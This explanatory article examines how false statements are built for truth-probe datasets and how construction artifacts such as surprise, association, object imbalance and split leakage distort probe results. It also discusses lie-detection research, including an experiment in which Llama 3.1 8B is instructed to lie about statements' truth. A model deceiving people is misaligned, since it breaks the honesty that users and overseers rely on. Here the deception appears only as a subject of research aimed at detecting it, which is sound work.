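# How False Statements Are Made for Datasets That Train Truth Probes

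## What a truth probe is and why its false examples matter

A truth probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activity to predict whether a statement the model is processing is true. It turns the numbers that the model computes while processing a sentence such as "Lyon is in France" into a score, high for true and low for false, without changing the model. Researchers build truth probes because a model can output a false statement even when its internal activity contains enough information to identify the statement as false. A good probe would use that information to detect the falsehood.

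Researchers developed the method in 2023. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a classifier on the internal activity of OPT-6.7b and Llama 2 7b, both small models by present standards. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used simpler probes on the Llama 2 family. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, still train probes on Marks and Tegmark's statements about cities and Spanish vocabulary, but for the newer models Llama 3.3, Gemma 3 and Gemma 4. *Social Priors* (2026) fits a probe for Qwen3-32B on statements of the same two kinds. Any flaw in those statements can therefore affect recent probes as well as those from 2023.

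Researchers can easily build the true half of such a dataset by copying facts from a list of world cities or a periodic table. Nobody publishes a table of false facts, so researchers have to make the false half themselves, and there are several ways to do it.

### Training a probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. To train a probe, a researcher feeds the model a statement and records the activation at one layer and one token. The researcher repeats this for hundreds or thousands of statements, each labeled true or false, then fits the probe, a classifier that predicts the label from the activation.

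The choice of token matters because these models read from left to right. The activation at "is" in "Lyon is in France" cannot reflect anything about France, so a probe has to read the end of the sentence. Azaria and Mitchell read the last token, a detail missing from their paper that Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) found in the original code and reported in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* Marks and Tegmark read the full stop, a choice supported by an experiment. They gave Llama 2 13B a prompt that ended with the false claim that Chicago is in Canada and asked whether it was true. Then they replaced single activations, one position and layer at a time, with those from the same prompt about Toronto, and recorded how far the model's answer moved towards "TRUE". Activations over the end of the statement and its full stop were among those that moved it. The full stop also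 has an advantage over the last word, where the activation partly reflects which word it is, so sentences ending in "China" may cluster together whether they are true or not.

The layer is usually near the middle of the model. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) choose it by dividing the distance between the true and false activations by the spread of each class around its own average.

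Azaria and Mitchell's classifier was a small neural network. Most later probes are linear. They multiply each number in the activation by a weight, add up the products and compare the total with a threshold. The weights form a vector, which defines a direction in the space of activations. Researchers call this the truth direction, which is accurate only if the probe has learned to detect truth.

The simplest way to get a direction requires no optimisation at all. Average the activations of the true statements, average those of the false ones, and subtract:

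θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Here μ⁺ is the mean of the true activations and μ⁻ is the mean of the false ones. The score of a new activation x is the dot product θ · x. A natural threshold is the midpoint between the scores of the two means, as in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026). This is the difference-in-means probe, which Marks and Tegmark call a mass-mean probe.

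Logistic regression, the common alternative, finds the weights that best predict the labels across all the training activations. Its direction therefore depends on the scatter within each class as well as the two means, and it can differ from the difference in means. Marks and Tegmark point out that when an unrelated feature lies along a direction that is not perpendicular to the truth direction, logistic regression tilts away from the truth direction to cancel the interference. This helps it classify but makes it a worse estimate of where truth lies. They also prove that if both classes have Gaussian distributions with the same covariance matrix Σ, logistic regression with unlimited data arrives at Σ⁻¹θ, the difference in means θ corrected for scatter. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) applies logistic regression to final-token activations, after subtracting their mean,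 and keeps 30% of each dataset for testing.

A common measure on the test statements is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A value near 0 means the probe separates the classes but scores the false statements higher.

Azaria and Mitchell set a harder test by training the probe on all topics but one and testing it on the topic left out. A probe that had only memorised facts about cities would fail on chemical elements. But this gives little protection against a flaw that all the topics share. If the same rule produced the false statements about cities and elements, its side effects will appear in both, and the probe can score well by detecting them.

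### What can separate the two classes

Neither fitting procedure refers to truth. The labels only sort the activations into two groups, and any property that differs on average between the groups will contribute to θ. Probes in general have long had this problem. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) demonstrates it in a setting where the concept is known to be absent from the activations. The probe still indicates that the concept is present, as long as the activations contain a correlated feature.

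Bao and colleagues replaced the weights of Llama 3.1 8B with random numbers, and the probes' performance fell to about chance. The probes therefore rely on something the model learned in training, but it may not be a representation of truth. A trained model also encodes how probable a sentence is and which names go together, and randomising the weights destroys that information along with any representation of truth.

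Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) note in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that natural text mixes truth up with style, topic and word frequency. Dataset makers therefore prefer short sentences on a fixed template, each stating one fact with three parts. In "Lyon is in France", Lyon is the subject, "is in" the relation and France the object. With the template fixed, style and topic hardly vary, and the maker can turn a true statement into a false one by changing only the object. But changing the object can also change at least three features of the sentence besides its truth.

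Truth is the one the researcher wants. A statement is true if the relation holds between the subject and the object.

Surprise is how improbable the model finds the text. A language model assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it, and the logarithms of these probabilities add up to the log probability of the whole text. Perplexity is the same quantity per token, turned upside down:

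perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) )

for a text of n tokens t₁ to tₙ. A surprising text has a low log probability and a high perplexity. Surprise and truth are related, since the training text of a good model presumably contains more true sentences about Lyon than false ones, but they are different things. Azaria and Mitchell observe that the probability of a sentence depends heavily on its length and on how common its words are. A true sentence about an obscure town may well surprise a model more than a popular misconception does. Negation can turn the relationship around altogether. After the words "The city of Paris is not in", Llama 2 70B rates "France" the most probable country, and the resulting sentence is false.

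Association is how strongly the model links the subject with the object, whether or not the stated relation holds between them. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, give the example of Barack Obama and Chicago. The two names often occur together, and a model can use that link to say, correctly, that Obama studied in Chicago or, incorrectly, that he was born there. To test whether a wrong answer rests on such a link, they block information from the subject's tokens and measure how much the model's next-word predictions shift. They class the error as associated if the shift is larger than the average for correct answers. In Llama 3 and Mistral models, the activations behind these errors largely overlap with those behind correct answers, which makes it harder to read truth from the activations.

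Association and surprise are easily confused because a strange object is usually both surprising and weakly associated with the subject. Surprise depends on the whole text, including its wording, while association depends only on the subject and object. A clumsily phrased sentence about Lyon and France may be surprising even though the two names are closely associated.

The overlap may lie partly in the models as well as in the datasets. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a tiny one-layer model on artificial facts and traced how a truth signal could arise in it. They propose that the model contrasts the object it predicts for a subject with the object actually in the text, and that a mismatch leaves a pattern a linear probe can pick up. In their artificial data, the true object is by definition the frequent one, so a mismatch is both false and unexpected. A dataset can help show whether large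 models do something more abstract, but only if its false statements separate falsity from unexpectedness. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), which relies on truth probes, lists among its limitations that the probes may follow coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

### An invented example

An example with invented numbers shows how much damage a rival feature can do. Suppose truth, surprise and association are three features at right angles to each other in a model's activations. Surprise is scored in reverse, so a higher value means a more expected sentence. The false statements in the training set were made by replacing objects at random, which also made them improbable and poorly associated. The average true statement scores higher than the average false one by 1 on truth, 2 on surprise and 2 on association.

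The difference-in-means direction is the list of gaps, θ = (1, 2, 2). Its length is √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3, and its truth component is 1, only a third of that. On new statements made in the same way, the average true statement outscores the average false one by 1×1 + 2×2 + 2×2 = 9 points, and truth contributes 1 of them. If the scatter within each class is modest, the probe will look excellent.

Now take a test set in which the last two gaps are reversed. Negated sentences are a plausible source: "Lyon is not in Vietnam" is true but an odd thing to write, and "Lyon is not in France" is false but joins two closely linked names. The gaps are now 1, −2 and −2, and the score gap is

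1×1 + 2×(−2) + 2×(−2) = 1 − 4 − 4 = −7.

The average true statement now scores 7 points below the average false one. Unless the score distributions are skewed, the probe will rank most true-false pairs in the wrong order and do worse than chance, even though the activations encode truth and the probe gives it a positive weight.

On a milder test set, where true and false statements do not differ on average in surprise or association, the score gap is 1. The sign is right, but the probe still gives double weight to these two features, which are now pure noise, and their variation could easily hide the signal.

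Two changes to the training data can solve this problem. One is to pool the original statements with an equal number of reversed ones. The average of (1, 2, 2) and (1, −2, −2) is (1, 0, 0), which lies wholly on truth. Marks and Tegmark give essentially this reason for training on statements together with their negations. The other is to choose false statements that are as expected and as well associated as the true ones, which prevents the unwanted gaps. Switching to logistic regression does not reliably solve the problem, because it also finds (1, 2, 2) if the scatter is equal along all three features and uncorrelated.

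Real activations have thousands of dimensions and features that are not at right angles, so a score gap of exactly −7 is unlikely, but the reversal does happen. Von Klinski and colleagues built one test set in which the correct answer breaks a formatting instruction and the wrong answer obeys it. Nearly all the earlier probes they tried on Llama 3.3 70B scored below chance on it.

The size of the unwanted gaps depends largely on the construction method, the rule the dataset's maker uses to produce false statements. The table below applies five such rules to two true statements, "Lyon is in France" and "Hydrogen has atomic number 1". The change from 1 to 34 is Azaria and Mitchell's example, and the other false statements are illustrations.

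| Construction method | Rule | Resulting false statement | What may separate the classes besides truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random substitution | Draw a new object at random from a pool | Hydrogen has atomic number 34 | Surprise, association, and how often each object occurs in each class |
| Object swap | Exchange objects between true facts, so that each occurs equally often in both classes | Lyon is in Japan (and, in exchange, Osaka is in France) | Surprise and association |
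| Near miss | Choose a wrong object close in meaning to the right one, or nearly as probable to the model | Lyon is in Switzerland | Surprise and association, probably with smaller gaps |
| Numerical perturbation | Change a number by a chosen amount | Hydrogen has atomic number 2 | The size of the change, and how common the new number is |
| Written false claim | Compose a falsehood as a sentence of its own | Lyon is a Belgian port on the North Sea | Wording, length and style, as well as surprise and association |

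## Replacing the right answer with a random wrong one

Random substitution needs little more than a table of facts and a random number generator. Azaria and Mitchell used it for five of the six topics in their 2023 True-False dataset, which other researchers have reused in whole or in part. They downloaded tables with a row for each item and a column for each property. The row for hydrogen, for example, lists its atomic number, symbol, standard state (gas), group and a distinctive fact (that it is the most abundant element in the universe).

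Putting a table entry into a fixed template gives a true statement, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1". To make a false one, Azaria and Mitchell used the entry for the same property from another row, picked at random. If the two entries were identical, for example because both elements are gases, they picked again until the entries differed.

This rule determines how often each wrong answer appears. Suppose the table has N rows and the correct value v appears in n_v of them. If every row has the same chance, the probability of ending up with a particular wrong value u is

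P(u) = n_u / (N − n_v)

where n_u is the number of rows that contain u. A country with fifty cities in the table is therefore fifty times as likely to turn up in a false statement about Lyon as a country with one. Some objects can still be much more common in one class than in the other, a fault that object swaps correct.

### How well the probe did

The finished dataset has 6,084 statements, about half of them true. Azaria and Mitchell's probe was a network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. They trained it on five topics, tested it on the sixth, and averaged three runs with different starting weights. Servedio and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 20 probes for each layer. The accuracies below are for Llama 2 7B at layer 16, the layer with the best average of the five that both teams tried. The last column shows the accuracy of a classifier of the same design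 that Azaria and Mitchell trained on the output of BERT, an older and much smaller language model.

| Topic | Source of the facts | Statements | Probe, original | Probe, reproduction | BERT classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | SimpleMaps | 1,458 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.54 |
| Inventions | Wikipedia's list of inventors | 876 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| Elements | PubChem's periodic table | 930 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
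| Animals | National Geographic Kids | 1,008 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| Companies | Forbes Global 2000, top 200 | 1,200 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| Scientific facts | ChatGPT, which also wrote the false statements | 612 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| Average | | | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.54 |

Guessing would score about 0.5. The reproduction's score on every topic was within two percentage points of the original, so the scores are reliable. But both teams used the same released statements, so their agreement isn't evidence about whether those statements have flaws.

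Azaria and Mitchell suggest that the probe did better on cities than on elements because the model's training text contains more about cities. This is plausible, but they did not test it. The elements topic also mixes atomic numbers, symbols, states and groups, and any of these could lower the average. Separate scores for each property would help explain the gap.

The BERT result rules out some trivial explanations. If the false statements were longer or clumsier in a way that any language model can detect, and this held across topics, the BERT classifier should have detected the difference. With about 6,000 statements, sampling noise is roughly one percentage point, so BERT's small excess over chance is probably real, but it is far too small to explain an accuracy of 0.83.

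Surprise and association remain possible explanations. A model can register "Oranjestad is a city in Vietnam" as odd only if it has learned that Oranjestad usually goes with Aruba, and BERT may not have learned enough for that. Llama 2 7B has probably learned more, so its activations may contain a strong signal of oddness that BERT's output lacks. The baseline also misses cues that work within only one topic, and these cues can help a probe trained and tested on that topic.

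In another check, Azaria and Mitchell shuffled the labels and retrained the probe on activations from OPT-6.7b. Its accuracy on the training data fell from 86.4% to 62.5%. The probe therefore cannot simply memorise thousands of statements and must be using some regularity in them, though not necessarily truth.

A more revealing test used falsehoods that the model itself had written. Azaria and Mitchell gave OPT-6.7b a true statement, had it write the next sentence, and asked three people to check the resulting 245 statements. Probes trained on the whole True-False dataset reached an accuracy of only 0.64 at the best layer. The AUROC was 0.76, so part of the problem was the threshold, and tuning it on 30% of the sentences raised accuracy on the rest to 0.71. Before the tuning, the probe classified about 70% of the sentences as true, though slightly under half were. Azaria and Mitchell took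 this as a hint that the probe may accept any sentence that seems plausible.

That is what one would expect from a probe trained on implausible falsehoods, but part of the explanation may be that the generated sentences were also less clear-cut. The judges marked "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" as false, but Azaria and Mitchell point out that it is true in winter. Servedio and colleagues trained and tested probes on statements that Llama 2 7B had generated in answer to quiz questions, and the probes averaged only 0.59 at layer 16. Generated statements are therefore hard to classify even for probes trained on similar ones.

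### Absurd answers of the right type

A dataset maker can draw the wrong answer from any pool of objects or only from objects of the right type. Drawing from any pool could produce "Lyon is in helium". Helium is not a place, so a probe could tell this sentence from a true one without any information about Lyon. Azaria and Mitchell avoided this problem by always drawing the wrong answer from the same column as the right answer, so that a country replaces a country.

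The same-column rule does not guarantee a sensible sentence. Servedio and colleagues complain that the dataset contains trivially false statements such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". Flying is a form of locomotion, so this sentence obeys the rule. But the column covers all the animals in the table, so the rule ensures only that the object suits the relation, not that it suits the subject. A probe could reject the sentence by detecting that the model associates zebras only weakly with flight, rather than by detecting that the sentence is false.

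Random replacement works worst on columns of free text. In one false statement, the whale has a tubular snout and large ears and is good at digging up termites, a description that probably belongs to the aardvark. Untidy tables also cause problems. "The crocodile has a habitat of various" comes from a table entry that reads only "various", and it is hard to say what would make the sentence true or false.

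A stricter rule would make the wrong answers more plausible by drawing them only from similar subjects, for example by replacing a zebra's property with that of another hoofed mammal. Servedio and colleagues instead rebuilt the dataset with wrong answers to which the model assigns high probability.

### Pools of different sizes, and other faults

The number of possible wrong answers varies between columns. An element's standard state is solid, liquid or gas, which leaves two wrong answers, while a city could be in any of about two hundred countries. Servedio and colleagues argue that facts with few possible values are easier to evaluate, which biases the comparison. When they rebuilt the dataset, they left out statements about whether a name belongs to a city or a country, because these have only two possible answers.

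But a small pool can also make the task harder. Rejecting "Bromine is a gas" requires the specific fact that bromine is a liquid, whereas a model can reject "Lyon is in Vietnam" from the rough information that Lyon is in Europe, since most randomly drawn countries are not. The published scores don't show which effect is larger, because they average over all the properties in a topic. Differences between topics may therefore reflect which columns the tables contain as well as what the model has learned.

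Azaria and Mitchell's code also lacks a fixed random seed, the starting number that makes a series of random draws repeatable. Running it again produces different false statements, so Servedio and colleagues could not regenerate the dataset. Azaria and Mitchell did release the finished statements, so anyone can still repeat the experiment on them. Drawing several new sets from the same tables and comparing the scores would show how much the results depend on one particular draw, but neither team reports doing this.

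A more serious fault is that the dataset takes no account of which facts the model has learned. If Llama 2 7B's training data never mentioned a town, the model has no basis for telling the true statement about the town's country from the false one. *Localizing Lying in Llama* (2023) dealt with this by keeping a statement only if Llama 2 7B Chat classified it correctly with a probability above 0.85. It then used the remaining statements to study the larger Llama 2 70B Chat. This filter probably favours absurd falsehoods, since a small model is likely to assign those the highest probability of being false.

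### The same falsehoods in later papers

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, took four sets of statements from the True-False dataset: 186 on element symbols, 164 on classes of animals, 406 on inventors' home countries and 561 scientific facts. They added Marks and Tegmark's cities and Spanish vocabulary, which brought the total to 3,167 basic statements. Their choice of templates excluded the statements about a flying zebra and a termite-eating whale but kept "The giant anteater is a fish." They then negated all the statements, joined pairs with "and" or "or", and translated some into German. A wrong answer drawn at random in 2023 could therefore reappear in several forms, including a true negation such as "The giant anteater is not a fish."

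Two papers from 2025 took their statements from Bürger and colleagues. In one, *Pruning Weights but Not Truth*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied pruning, which sets some of a model's weights to zero to save memory. They trained logistic regression probes on Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on topics left out of training. The probes scored 0.99 on cities and 0.73 on inventors with the intact model, and 0.90 and 0.64 after a standard pruning method had removed half the weights.

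In *Quantized but Deceptive?*, Fu, Long and colleagues (2025) studied quantized models, which store each weight with fewer bits. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a statement, told it to lie about whether the statement was true, and trained probes on its activations just before the answer. On topics left out of training, the probes' accuracy was close to 1 in the upper layers, with or without quantization, and was nearly the same when the model was told to be honest. They conclude that the model still "knows" the truth when it lies. But a false statement, such as that the giant anteater is a fish, is equally implausible under either instruction, so a probe that detected implausibility could give the same result. Their conclusion therefore depends on how the false statements were made, two years earlier.

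Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt-Guided Internal States for Hallucination Detection of Large Language Models*, computed a difference-in-means direction for each of the six True-False topics in the last layer of Llama 2 7B Chat. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity ranged from 0.25 for cities and inventions to 0.70 for animals and scientific facts, so much of each direction is specific to its topic. The directions may be more similar in the middle layers, where Azaria and Mitchell's probe was more accurate.

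When Zhang and colleagues presented each statement with a question about whether it was correct, the similarities rose to between 0.73 and 0.85. The shared part could be truth, or it could be implausibility, which random substitution introduces into every topic that uses it.

Some labels in the inventors set are also wrong. Bürger and colleagues report that their truth direction failed to separate true from false statements in this set. One of their examples is "Gideon Sundback did not live in the U.S.", which is labelled "true". Sundback, who developed the modern zip, came from Sweden but emigrated to the United States and worked there for most of his life. The label is therefore wrong, and the statement without "not" is an accidental truth, labelled "false" although it is true.

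The redrawing rule can still let a true statement be labeled false because it compares the new value only with the one in the table. By the formula above, if 40% of the rows list the United States, an inventor listed under Sweden who also lived in the United States has a slightly over 40% chance of getting a "false" statement that is true. Some of the low scores on inventors may come from such errors rather than from the model or the probe.

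### The case for random substitution

Random substitution rarely produces a true statement by accident when a relation has only one correct answer. An element has one symbol and one atomic number, so any different value is wrong and nobody has to check the resulting statement. The scientific facts took much more work because two people had to verify them, and Azaria and Mitchell removed 48 that at least one of the two had questioned. Random substitution also needs little source data, since a table of 200 companies was enough for 1,200 statements. These advantages make it a reasonable first test, and a probe that misses an obvious falsehood, such as the claim that zebras fly, is unlikely to detect a subtle error.

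The method also tests facts that newer models clearly know. When Azaria and Mitchell asked OPT-6.7b whether statements were true, it was right about 54% of the time, even with several labeled examples in the prompt. In the quantization paper, Fu and colleagues asked the same kind of question about the affirmative statements in Bürger and colleagues' collection. Without quantization, two models from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 72B, answered 97% and 99% correctly.

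Such high accuracy is useful for studying lies, because a model's wrong answers are then unlikely to come from a lack of knowledge. But it also removes one of the original reasons for probing these statements, since newer models classify nearly all of them correctly when asked.

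## Swapping answers between true facts

When a dataset maker replaces the right country with a wrong one, some countries can end up in more true statements than false ones. If this happens to China, a probe can beat chance by detecting the word "China", without using any information about the city. An object swap prevents this by making every object appear as often in false statements as in true ones.

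Reading activations at the full stop instead of the last word does not remove the problem. On a web page accompanying their paper, Marks and Tegmark plot Llama 13B's activations at the full stops of sentences that join two statements about cities. Sentences that name the same country in both halves seem to form their own cluster, so the activation at the full stop still contains information about the countries named earlier.

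### How large the leak can be

An invented set of 100 cities has 40 in China and 10 in each of six other countries. Each city gets one true statement and one false one. The simplest way to make the false statement is to replace the right country with one of the other six, chosen with equal probability. The 60 cities outside China then produce 60 × 1/6 = 10 false statements that end in "China", against 40 true ones, so 80% of the "China" statements are true.

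Each of the other countries appears at the end of 10 true statements and, on average, 15 false ones. A classifier given only the country therefore does best by answering "true" for China and "false" for every other country, which gets 40 + 6 × 15 = 130 of the 200 statements right, or 65%. A classifier given only the object is called an object-only baseline. If its accuracy is above chance, the objects carry information about the labels.

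The dataset maker can shrink the leak by drawing each wrong country in proportion to its frequency among the true statements. A city outside China now gets "China" with probability 40/90, because its own country's 10 cities drop out of the draw. That produces about 27 false "China" statements, which is closer to the 40 that an exact swap gives but still too few, because only the 60 cities outside China can get "China" as a wrong answer.

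| How the wrong country is chosen | "China" statements, true and false | Share of them that are true | Statements for each other country, true and false | Accuracy of the object-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong countries equally likely | 40 and 10 | 80% | 10 and 15 | 65% |
| In proportion to frequency | 40 and 26.7 | 60% | 10 and 12.2 | 56.7% |
| Exact swap | 40 and 40 | 50% | 10 and 10 | 50% |

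The leak directly affects a difference-in-means probe. If false answers are drawn with every country equally likely, "China" ends 40% of the true statements and 10% of the false ones, so the probe's direction includes 0.3 times whatever the word "China" contributes to an activation. Drawing countries by their frequency in the true statements reduces this factor to 0.13, and an exact swap reduces it to zero.

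### Making an exact swap

Sorting the facts by country makes an exact swap possible without random draws. Each city gets the country listed m rows further down, where m is the number of cities in the largest country, and the count continues from the top when the list runs out. In the invented set, m is 40, so the Chinese cities get the countries in rows 41 to 80, and the last 40 cities on the list get "China". No city can get its own country, because no country fills more than m rows.

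All the cities in one country may then get the same wrong country. To break up this pattern, the dataset maker can repeatedly pick two false statements at random and swap their countries, undoing any swap that makes a statement true. The swaps do not change how often each country appears.

The method fails if more than half the facts have the same answer. If 60 of the 100 cities were in China, the swap would have to put "China" in 60 false statements, but only the 40 cities outside China could be falsely placed there. The dataset maker would have to drop at least 20 Chinese cities. If exactly half the cities are in China, the swap is possible, but every city outside China gets "China" as its wrong answer.

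Each fact also has to appear in both classes. Suppose a dataset maker keeps half the facts as they are and swaps objects only within the other half. If each object belongs to a single fact, as with most translations, every object appears in only one class, so a classifier given only the object could in principle label the whole dataset correctly.

### Marks and Tegmark's cities and Spanish words

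For their cities dataset, which later researchers have borrowed, Marks and Tegmark drew the wrong countries at random instead of swapping answers exactly. They took cities with more than 500,000 inhabitants in widely recognised countries from the GeoNames list, then dropped city-states and any city that shared its name with another on the list. They wrote one true and one false statement for each remaining city, 1,496 statements in all. They drew each wrong country with a probability equal to its frequency among the true statements. They say they did this to prevent statements that end in "China" from being disproportionately true.

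Since the drawn country must be wrong, this presumably gives the same probabilities as Azaria and Mitchell's redrawing rule, so a small leak should remain in both datasets. Its size depends mainly on the countries with the most cities, which in Marks and Tegmark's set are China and India. If one country has a share p of the cities and the rest are spread thinly over many countries, the object-only rule scores about (1 + p²)/2. A country with a fifth of the cities would give 52%, far too low to explain probes' high accuracy on this set. Counting the countries in each class of the released data would give the exact figure.

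For the Spanish-English set, Marks and Tegmark put a list of common Spanish words and their English translations into the template "The Spanish word '[Spanish word]' means '[English word]'." They kept the correct translations for half the Spanish words and gave the other half random wrong ones from the English words in the same list. This produced statements such as "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'" ("silla" means "chair"). Marks, who speaks Spanish, then deleted statements whose Spanish word had several possible translations or was otherwise ambiguous. The set has 354 statements.

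Drawing false answers from the same list as the true ones keeps the false class from having its own vocabulary, but it balances the words only on average. Each Spanish word appears once, in either a true or a false statement. Unless two Spanish words share a translation, an English word can appear in at most one true statement, while the number of false statements it appears in is random. The list also mixes nouns with verbs, so a random draw could produce "'silla' means 'to imagine'". A model could classify that sentence as false from the form of the words, since "silla" doesn't look like a Spanish infinitive.

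The manual check is meant to catch swapped statements that happen to be true. These are unlikely for large cities with unique names but much more likely for words, because a translation taken from one entry may also be correct for another.

### A third class of statements

More recent datasets apply similar methods to rarer facts. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, built three datasets, one each on city locations, the diseases that drugs treat, and word meanings. Each contains true statements, false statements and a third class, "neither". They tested probes for these classes on 16 models released in 2024, from the Gemma, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen 2.5 families.

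For the city dataset, they took 1,400 names from GeoNames, half of them the most populous cities and half a random sample of other places with at least 30,000 inhabitants. If cities in several countries shared a name, they counted each of those countries as correct. They then sampled pairs of a city and an incorrect country, producing statements such as "The city of Dharān is located in Ecuador." They give no weights for the draw, so it is unclear whether countries are balanced among the ordinary statements.

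For the drug dataset, they sampled a wrong disease for each drug from the indications listed in DrugBank, a pharmaceutical database. The wrong disease could not share a word with any disease on the drug's correct list. This prevents some accidental truths, such as replacing "lung cancer" with "cancer", but not others, such as replacing "hypertension" with "high blood pressure". They compiled the correct list from only the first sentence of each DrugBank entry, so a disease they treated as wrong could be listed as correct in a later sentence. For the word dataset, they describe how they built the statements from dictionary entries but not how they chose the wrong words.

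Negation corrects much of the imbalance that the unspecified draw of wrong countries may cause. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad use city-country pairs both with and without "not". "The city of Dharān is located in Ecuador" is false and "The city of Dharān is not located in Ecuador" is true, so using both adds one "Ecuador" to each class. If every pair appeared in both forms, each country would appear equally often in true and false statements, however unevenly the wrong countries were drawn. The actual totals are close to even, with 2,768 true and 2,732 false statements about cities.

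This balance holds only for the pooled statements. "China" may still indicate truth in sentences without "not" and falsehood in sentences with it. A linear probe can use that pattern only if the activations contain a signal for the combination of "China" and "not", because adding up separate signals for the two words cannot capture it.

By design, the third class has no object balance. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad wanted statements that a model could not have learned anything about, so they generated names from the letter patterns of real ones and removed any that matched a real place, drug or word. One resulting statement is "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Because "Marbate" never appears in a true or false statement, a classifier given only the object can identify the class.

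Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that the models encode a third signal, distinct from true and false. The invented names stand in for missing knowledge, but a signal that only marks unfamiliar names would give the same result. Testing on a new topic rules out a probe that has memorised particular names, but not one that detects unfamiliar names in general. Real but obscure cities would make a better test, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad suggest trying more natural examples.

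### How balance can push a probe below chance

If a researcher balances the objects and then splits the statements at random into training and test sets, any imbalance in the training set appears in reverse in the test set. Suppose "India" ends five true and five false statements, and eight of the ten go into training. If those eight include all five true ones, both test statements must be false, and a probe that has learned to associate "India" with truth will get both wrong.

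There are 45 ways to choose two test statements from the ten. In 20 of them, both test statements have the same label, so most training statements have the opposite label, and a rule that predicts the majority training label gets both wrong. In the other 25, the training set has four statements with each label, and the rule gets one of the two test statements right whichever label it predicts. Its average accuracy is 25/45 × 1/2, or about 28%.

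The effect shrinks as the dataset grows. With an 80/20 split and m test statements for a given object, the rule scores roughly 0.36/√m below 50%. For "India", it would score about 44% with 32 test statements and between 47% and 48% with 200.

The subject can cause a larger error. In the cities set, each city appears in one true statement and one false one. After a random 80/20 split, about 80% of the test statements have the other statement about the same city in the training set, with the opposite label. A rule that predicted only from each city's training label would be wrong on all of these and right on about half of the rest, for an accuracy of about 10%.

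One such case came up in the discussion of an online post, *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (an XOR is true when exactly one of two features is present). The experiment used a copy of Llama 2 13B with shuffled weights, which should contain no usable knowledge of geography. Truth probes trained on 80% of the roughly 1,500 city statements and their negations scored below 50% on the remaining 20%. The experimenter tentatively suggested that the probes had picked up chance imbalances in words such as "India", which were necessarily reversed in the test part. The probes could easily fit such imbalances because they had 5,120 weights and only about 2,400 training statements.

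The effect can only slightly lower the score of a probe that works well, but it distorts controls more. If a model with shuffled weights scores 40% because of the split, the gap between it and the intact model looks ten points larger than it should. A score below 50% caused only by the split may also look like evidence that a feature has reversed its relation to truth, as can happen with negated sentences.

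Marks and Tegmark used a random 80/20 split when they trained and tested a probe on the same dataset, so the effect could have influenced those scores. When they tested on a different dataset, they used all of it, and the problem did not arise. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad kept each city-country pair and its negation in the same part of the split, so no pair appears in both training and testing, but the same city can still appear in both with different countries.

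Splitting the data by subject or object fixes this. Splitting by subject puts both statements about Lyon in the same set, training or test. Splitting by object keeps all statements that end in "France" together, and it also tests whether the probe works on countries absent from its training data.

A dataset maker can do both by dividing the countries into two groups before making any false statements, then swapping answers only within each group. In the invented set, China and four other countries could form a training group of 80 cities, leaving two countries with 20 cities for testing. China has exactly half of the training cities, so an exact swap is still possible. Two test countries are too few for a serious experiment, but the procedure works with a longer list.

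### What a swap leaves in place

A little algebra shows what an exact swap removes. Write the activation for a statement with subject s and object o as

x(s, o) = c + a(s) + b(o) + g(s, o)

where c is common to all the statements, a(s) depends only on the subject, b(o) depends only on the object, and g(s, o) depends on the two together. If every subject and every object appears equally often in both classes, the first three terms have the same average in each class. They cancel when the probe subtracts the means, which leaves

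θ = mean of g over the true pairs − mean of g over the false pairs.

The individual words contribute nothing to this direction. Truth is part of g because it depends on both the city and the country, and so is the association between them. Marks and Tegmark suggest that a model may have a feature for "close association". Such a feature would separate the true pairs from the false ones almost as well as truth does. If Lyon and Osaka exchange countries, "France" and "Japan" each appear once in a true statement and once in a false one. But both false statements still pair a city with a country that the model rarely associates with it, and the model is likely to assign both a low probability.

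## Choosing wrong answers close to the right one

A near miss is a wrong answer close to the right one, which makes it less far-fetched than a swapped answer. It can be close in meaning, as Belgium is to France, or in probability, when the model assigns the false sentence nearly as high a probability as the true one.

Wrong answers that are close in meaning to the right one are often also probable under the model, but word frequency affects probability too. Luxembourg is closer in meaning to France than Canada is, yet a model may assign a higher probability to "Lyon is in Canada" than to "Lyon is in Luxembourg" because "Canada" is a much more common word.

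A dataset maker who chooses wrong answers by meaning can reuse them for every model. Choosing them by a model's probabilities requires a new dataset for each model, which makes scores harder to compare between models.

### Close in meaning

In stress tests of language models, *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) replaces a correct answer with a plausible wrong one from the same field. If the right answer is Newton, the wrong one might be Leibniz.

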